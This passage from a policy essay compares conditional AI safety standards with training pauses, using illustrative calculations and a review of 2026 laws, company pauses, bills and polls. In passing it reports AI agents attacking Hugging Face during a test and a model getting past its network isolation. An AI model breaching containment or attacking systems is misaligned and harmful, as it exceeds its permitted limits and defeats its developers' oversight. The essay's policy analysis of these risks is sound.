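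A training pause also needs a conditional standard for existing models, because it leaves them running. *The Closing Window* points out that if some of those models were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters that could run them. Deciding which models the new chips may run would require capability tests and evidence about safeguards. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of models that OpenAI had already trained, so a ban on new training starting that week would not have prevented it.

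### Adoption, enforcement and detection

A complete pause acts like a standard that flags every system, so its detection rate and false alarm rate are both 100 percent. In the earlier example of 100 systems, it would hold back all 5 unsafe ones and all 95 safe ones. A pause is the right policy if even a system that passes the tests is too likely to be unsafe.

Perfect detection achieves nothing if governments don't adopt the pause or developers evade it. A simple way to compare the options is to multiply

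chance of adoption × chance of enforcement × detection rate

Suppose governments have a 60 percent chance of adopting a conditional standard, the standard flags 60 percent of unsafe systems, and governments enforce 70 percent of those flags. The standard would then stop about 25 percent of unsafe systems on average (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7). A pause that governments could enforce 80 percent of the time would stop the same share if its chance of adoption were about 32 percent (0.252/0.8).

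These values are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them.

| Change to the example | Unsafe systems the standard stops | Adoption chance at which a pause matches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 32% |
| The standard detects only 30% of unsafe systems | 13% | 16% |
| The standard detects 90% of them | 38% | 47% |
| Governments enforce the pause only half the time | 25% | 50% |

The comparison so far ignores false alarms. As before, let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the standard wrongly flags 10 percent of safe systems and a is the pause's chance of adoption, the expected benefits for the 100 systems are

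standard: 0.42 × (3M − 9.5F)

pause: 0.8a × (5M − 95F)

The 0.42 is the standard's chance of adoption multiplied by its chance of enforcement. Setting the two benefits equal gives the chance of adoption a pause needs to match the standard. A false alarm may do more harm under a pause, because a flag under a standard ends when the safeguards are ready, while a pause could last for years. In the last column of the table, a false alarm under a pause is therefore ten times as harmful.

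| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm under the standard | Break-even adoption, same cost under a pause | Break-even adoption, ten times the cost under a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | A pause can't break even |
| 100 | 38% | A pause can't break even |
| 1,000 | 32% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 32% |

False alarms can rule out a pause for lesser harms, but they hardly affect the choice for the worst catastrophes, where it depends on adoption, enforcement and detection. They also matter less as dangerous systems become more common. If 30 in 100 systems were unsafe instead of 5, the break-even figure in the second row would fall from 38 to 32 percent when the costs are the same.

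The calculation favours a pause in one respect, because it counts each system that the pause holds back as a harm prevented. If developers build the same systems with the same safeguards once the pause ends, the pause will only have postponed the harm.

It also treats the two policies as alternatives, although governments that reject a pause could still adopt a standard. If a failed campaign for a pause left the standard's chance of adoption unchanged, campaigning for a pause with a 10 percent chance of adoption would raise the share of unsafe systems stopped from 25 to 31 percent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.252). If a failed campaign halved the standard's chance of adoption, the share would fall to 19 percent. Leahy and Gabe feared the reverse effect, that support for standards would make a pause less likely. Nobody has measured either effect, but even a moderate one could outweigh a large improvement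 in the tests.

### Where the two sides part

After the debate that Alexander summarised, Manheim concluded that the participants differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. They disagreed, for example, about whether clear warnings will come before a catastrophe and whether people will act on them.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that very good standards, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected stronger signs of dangerous abilities to appear first, and he assumed that governments would coordinate internationally to regulate AI. He thought Anthropic's proposed threshold was well over 90 percent likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Even so, he thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1 percent risk of extinction were not being "responsible".

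A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that the outcome depends mainly on how hard AI is to align and that a delay of a few years would seldom change it. The commenter estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 percent. Christiano answered that good standards would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. His estimate therefore depends on governments being willing to maintain a conditional halt for many years, which is close to what supporters of a pause are asking for.

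The events of 2026 support only half of his prediction. Warnings came before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI made larger changes only afterwards. A much worse accident might leave no chance to make such changes.

The sides also differ on whether safety researchers need more advanced models. If they do, they can't make good use of the extra time from a pause at today's level. A pause is more useful if researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, as Karnofsky believed in 2023. People can disagree about this even if they agree completely about how dangerous AI is.

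Finally, people disagree about what would happen without more advanced AI. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but thought that a world without it would more likely than not suffer a catastrophe or severe decline within a century, for example through engineered pandemics. He therefore favoured short, targeted pauses over a permanent ban. Someone who expects the world to do well enough without better AI would see much less harm in a long pause, even one that holds back many safe systems.

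## What companies and governments have been willing to accept

Whether a standard is better than a pause depends partly on which one governments would adopt and enforce. Supporters of conditional standards have usually assumed that standards are easier to adopt, and the record up to December 2026 partly supports this. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that rely on companies' safety frameworks, while no government has ordered a general pause. But most of these laws let companies decide which models are too dangerous, and few give anyone the power to stop one.

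### Laws that leave the thresholds to companies

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Who sets the danger thresholds | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The developer | The European Commission, on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | The developer | Nobody |
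| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer | Nobody |

The EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but it is the easiest way to show compliance. A company that signs defines its own risk tiers and decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the company must reduce the risk before proceeding. Most large Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

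Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. No other law in the table goes as far. But this power applies to models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a model OpenAI never intended to release.

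California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, after a stronger bill failed. In 2024 the legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has neither requirement and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

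Much the same happened in New York. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Unlike a voluntary pledge, SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. But a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can also promise less in the document that binds it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its responsible scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic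 says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of covering every legal duty.

Illinois has also enacted safeguards in SB 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted efforts to weaken the laws in all three states. Congress had not passed any frontier AI law of its own.

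### Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now commits to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

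For some dangers, Anthropic recommends that developers do far more than it promises to do alone. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make chemical or biological weapons capable of far more destruction than past catastrophes, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to keep even well-funded attackers from stealing or reliably jailbreaking it. The company itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, apply them to more uses, research the most likely threats, and advise policymakers.

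Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it believes a company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy also contains a roadmap of safety targets, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal just because it failed to meet it. This puts some pressure on the company's staff, but the roadmap doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop if it misses a goal.

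Critics saw the change as the end of the idea that companies would restrain themselves. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says more mildly that Anthropic "dialed back" its language on pausing. The most serious problem is that conditional pledges can keep each other from ever taking effect. This happens if three companies each promise to be careful only when they are confident that the other two are, and none can check what the others are doing internally.

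OpenAI described the same difficulty in November, when it complained of making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, and that is a reason to have someone outside the companies check and enforce the standard. Anthropic agrees, and says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a safety argument and whether it was good enough.

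In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute went further, asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories argue that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are following even their own commitments.

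### The pauses companies chose

Within a year of Anthropic's change of policy, both it and OpenAI had stopped or delayed some of their most important work.

| Start | What the company stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied; some resumed fairly quickly | The Hugging Face breach |
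| August 2026 (announced) | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The breach, and early evidence about Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model that got past its network isolation |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

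OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a standard based on capability thresholds can restrain a company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level, and had never before paused any development over safety. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

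The pause was only partial, as OpenAI continued smaller training runs and any work on Astra that met its security rules. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. The September stop covered more of its work but ended after 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI itself decided when each pause began, what it covered and when the safeguards were good enough to end it.

In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, it had announced a longer delay than any of OpenAI's. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027, and will postpone it again if its security and alignment work isn't far enough along. Smaller research projects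 continue, and the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

This delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about a company's place in that race, but the effect on the technology as a whole is small. If ability doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves a developer's models about 21 percent less capable on a given date than they would otherwise have been (1 − 2^(−1.4/4)), and it doesn't delay competitors' models at all.

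Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and went public on 19 November. Investors will now learn about any delay when everyone else does, and some may press for shorter delays.

Companies seem willing to accept stricter limits when the limits apply to everyone. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

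### What became of the calls for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which collected tens of thousands of signatures, asked AI laboratories to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree. No major laboratory paused for six months, and no government imposed a moratorium on training. In October 2025, the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The newer demand therefore specifies when the ban would end, as a capability-gated standard would.

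Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter bill. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, companies developing advanced AI would have to suspend that work until a new federal department set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and executives who broke the law could face decades in prison. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027.

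Restrictions on building data centres have had more success. Voters passed more than 40 such local or state measures in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Sanders and other lawmakers had earlier proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. But many supporters are worried about electricity and water, and a company can build elsewhere. The votes show that people will accept a halt to something that they can see and that affects their bills. They are weaker evidence that people would accept a halt to training.

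The companies settled on "pacing" rather than a pause. By August 2026 all the frontier developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July. Axios calls the term more "anodyne" and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Pacing is easier to agree on than a pause partly because the word doesn't specify how much companies should slow down.

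CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". He nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is consistent with his opposition to binding rules.

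After Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, Reuters reported that the United States and China would open a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks on AI. Amodei welcomed the channel. It doesn't restrict either country, but governments that wanted a joint pause would need a channel like this to raise suspicions and answer them.

Trump's government has restricted frontier models despite his opposition to rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models, which CNA describes as the company's most advanced, on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The episode shows that a government can halt a frontier model within days when it wants to and has a legal tool. It also shows the drawback of relying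 on whatever tool is available, since export controls contain no test that a developer could pass to get its model back.

### Bills that would let someone stop a model

The incidents of 2026 changed what lawmakers asked for. Earlier laws mostly required disclosure, while most of the new proposals would give somebody the power to halt a model.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

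The bill would not have covered the breach that came just before it. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had not released the main model. OpenAI's own standard missed the breach because of the same gap between release and development.

Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would be registered with the Commerce Department, though the companies could pay them, and would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Commerce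 would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one. A law like this would apparently prevent a repeat of the June suspension.

Requiring a judge protects companies from arbitrary orders, but "foreseeable and imminent" harm is hard to prove before anyone has been hurt. If a judge took the phrase to mean "more likely than not", the law would treat missing a catastrophe as no worse than delaying a safe product. Anthropic's standard once required the company to act when it could not rule out the danger. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

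In his November essay, Amodei asks for considerably more than the October draft does. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when staff start using it. An agency would set capability thresholds and could stop a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific values for them. This would be a capability-gated standard run by the government, and it would also apply during development, where the voluntary standards failed in July.

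*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would give the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to set and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to their models and facilities. Unlike the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, they would not need the company's permission. The proposal doesn't specify who could stop a model whose safeguards fell short.

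California is also reconsidering. On 18 November, Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations include independent testing at every stage from training to release, the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut down their models.

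| Proposal | Who would decide what is too dangerous | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, through the $1 billion and 50-person limits | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Amodei's five principles | A qualified agency | Regulators, including during training |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Not specified |
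| California's recommendations | The state | The state, in an emergency |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress and a new department | The law itself, until requirements exist |

None of these had become law by the start of December. One obstacle is that companies want Congress to override state rules in exchange for their accepting federal ones. Anthropic's draft would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding new duties in the same areas, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws. Londono (2026) defends overriding the states in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, arguing that different rules in each state would be costly and confusing.

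The patchwork of state laws is a burden on companies, and frontier models are the same in every state. But if Congress overrides those laws with a weak standard, it will remove the only American rules that exist. Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed. This also goes beyond Anthropic's October draft bill, and it isn't clear whether the company will change the bill to match.

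Critics on both sides of the standards debate doubt that his principles would do enough. Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits but asks how they would have "teeth", since the main developers already test their models and invite outsiders to test them. Casar responded that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

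### Voters and votes

Polls suggest that the public would accept much stricter AI rules than companies and governments have. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Republicans were almost as supportive of rules as everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites similar figures, and adds that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

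Public support for stopping AI development depends on the question asked. In April 2023, a few days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 percent said they would. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about AI that exceeds human abilities. Sixty-four percent thought developers should either never build it or wait until they had proved it safe and controllable.

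These surveys differ too much in wording and date to show that rules are more popular than a pause by 11 or 16 points. The last figure also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, and the second group wants a conditional standard with a strict burden of proof. None of the surveys described what people might lose from a pause. But they do show that large majorities will accept slower progress, so it is hard to blame public opinion for the weakness of existing laws.

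Voters may still care more about other issues. In a November 2026 exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But that figure combines fear of dangerous models with anger about electricity bills, and 80,000 Hours estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing against the Republicans.

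That swing gave the Democrats 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. 80,000 Hours thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible, but overriding a veto would be very hard unless concern grows or the bill is weakened. It thinks both parties would probably support action against model weight theft and stricter export controls on China. It is less sure about mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches.

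Some Republicans are open to more. Senator Ted Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to press for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Even so, a bill that Trump would sign would probably resemble the Accord more than Amodei's principles.

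### Whether standards pass only while they don't bind

In three US cases up to mid-2026, a state or company dropped a duty to stop if a model was dangerous. California and New York each removed a rule that would have kept dangerous models off the market, and their governors then signed the remaining legislation. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop once that promise began to look burdensome.

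The EU is an exception, since its law lets the Commission withdraw a model. That power is new, and there is no public record of the Commission using it against a frontier model. OpenAI's August pause is also an exception, because the company accepted a costly halt that its standard called for. But OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face breach, so nobody can tell how it would have responded to the same test results if the breach hadn't happened.

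Since July, governments and companies have discussed binding rules much more seriously, probably more because of serious incidents than because of better-designed standards. A law passed in response to an accident may focus too narrowly on that accident, or fail to address it at all, as the Kill Switch Act would. If attention fades before Congress acts, legislators may again drop the power to stop a model to get the rest of a bill passed.

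A weak law can also be worse than a strong one that might not pass. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a standard is certain to pass but leads to a halt for only 10 percent of the systems it flags. With a detection rate of 60 percent, it stops 6 percent of unsafe systems. With the same detection rate, a standard that governments enforce 70 percent of the time would stop about 13 percent on average, even with only a 30 percent chance of passing (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). These numbers are invented too, but they show why the number of laws passed is a poor measure of how much protection people have.

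A binding standard also loses much of its political advantage over a pause. Both require an authority that can order a company to stop, inspectors who can check that it has, and assurance for companies that their competitors face the same rule. Trump's objection to slowing down applies to both. The binding standard still has more allies, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want shared thresholds and neither wants a general pause. It also requires nothing of developers whose models pass, so legislators who think the danger is exaggerated can vote for it. No legislature outside Europe has yet had to decide whether to adopt such a standard when a flag would halt a leading American company's newest model.
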